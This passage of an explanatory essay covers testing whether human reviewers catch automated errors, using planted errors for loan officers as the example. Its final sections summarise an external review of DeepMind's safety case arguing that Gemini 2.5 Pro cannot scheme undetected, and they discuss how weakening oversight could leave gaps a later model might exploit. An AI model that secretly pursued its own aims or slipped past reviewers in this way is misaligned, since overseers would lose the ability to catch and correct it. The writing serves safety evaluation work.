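| Errors that go through | 2 | 98 |
| Caught, if the bank plants 50 errors | 45 | 1 |

The two officers' logs look the same. Counting the errors that went through would be slow and incomplete, because a bad loan may take years to default and an applicant whom the bank wrongly refused never gets the chance to repay. If the bank plants errors, it knows the right answers right away. Even ten planted errors would be enough to tell these two officers apart, since the inattentive one has less than one chance in a thousand of catching three or more. Estimating a good officer's detection rate takes more than ten, because if she catches nine of them, her true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

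The example also shows a weakness in one of Colorado's forms of evidence. The inattentive officer decides against the machine's output 20 times a month, and the bank could offer each of those decisions as proof of her independence.

Airports already use planted errors. Their X-ray machines insert images of fictional weapons into pictures of real bags to test the screeners. A planted command also revealed how rarely Claude Code's testers caught a dangerous request. But an officer who rejects everything catches every planted error, so the bank also has to count how often she rejects good recommendations. And the bank can plant only errors that its own staff recognise as errors. If the machine is far better than they are, its remaining mistakes may look nothing like the planted ones, and a high score would then be weak evidence that the officer would catch them.

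### Time, information and the freedom to disagree

Time per decision is easy to record, and a very short time, like the fraud desk's twelve seconds, can prove that no proper review took place. A long time is much weaker evidence that one did, because a file can stay open on the officer's screen while the officer is away.

A record of what she consulted is better evidence. If she opened the bank statements and telephoned the employer before deciding, she at least had information to check the score against. This matters more as the machine improves, because she is often still useful only when she has information it lacks. But the record doesn't show whether she weighed that information, and it proves little if the machine chose which documents she saw.

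An officer may also notice an error and let it pass because objecting would be bad for her. A planted error can't distinguish her from a colleague who noticed nothing, since both approve the file. The bank would have to ask them afterwards, in a way that keeps their answers from being used against them. It could also compare what she must do to approve with what she must do to overrule. If approval takes one click and overruling takes a written justification and a manager's signature, she has formal authority to disagree but is discouraged from using it. Htin describes a harsher version for social workers who use predictive algorithms. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the system and a tragedy follows, and for the bias if they follow it and it discriminates. What happened to employees who overruled the machine and turned out to be wrong would be useful evidence of whether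 staff are protected when they disagree.

Of these measures, only planted errors directly test whether an officer catches mistakes, so a regulator who could ask for just one measure should probably ask for them. The others help explain a bad result. An officer who misses most planted errors may need more time, better information or a different manager, and the bank can't tell which from the score alone.

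### A safety case that assumed oversight works

AI developers face a similar problem of proof when they argue that a model is safe to use. Some write a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, because that would require both an awareness of its situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans, and tests suggested that the model lacked at least one of these.

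*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026) describes a three-month review by six outside reviewers. They questioned DeepMind's premise that humans under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, from which it concluded that a machine under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. DeepMind labelled its support for the premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no formal threat modelling, worked examples or empirical evidence. They found only a short paragraph stating that companies' oversight of employees has historically stopped all but the most skilled saboteurs, which they called an intuitive analogy.

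The reviewers also offered two counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases ordinary controls let a single harmful change through without any stealth. The CrowdStrike losses are well above the $1 billion that the reviewers set as the threshold for severe harm, but the Knight Capital loss is below it. The cases show that the premise is false as DeepMind stated it, although both were accidents and so don't show that a saboteur could count on getting a change past reviewers.

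The reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out its reasoning openly, but they couldn't tell whether the company had relied on the case when it released the model or meant it only as research. They also described how oversight could weaken even if no model was misaligned, because staff might rely on AI too much and leave gaps that a later model could exploit. DeepMind could test its premise as a bank would test a loan officer, by having trusted employees submit harmless changes that imitate sabotage and counting how many DeepMind's own reviewers stop.
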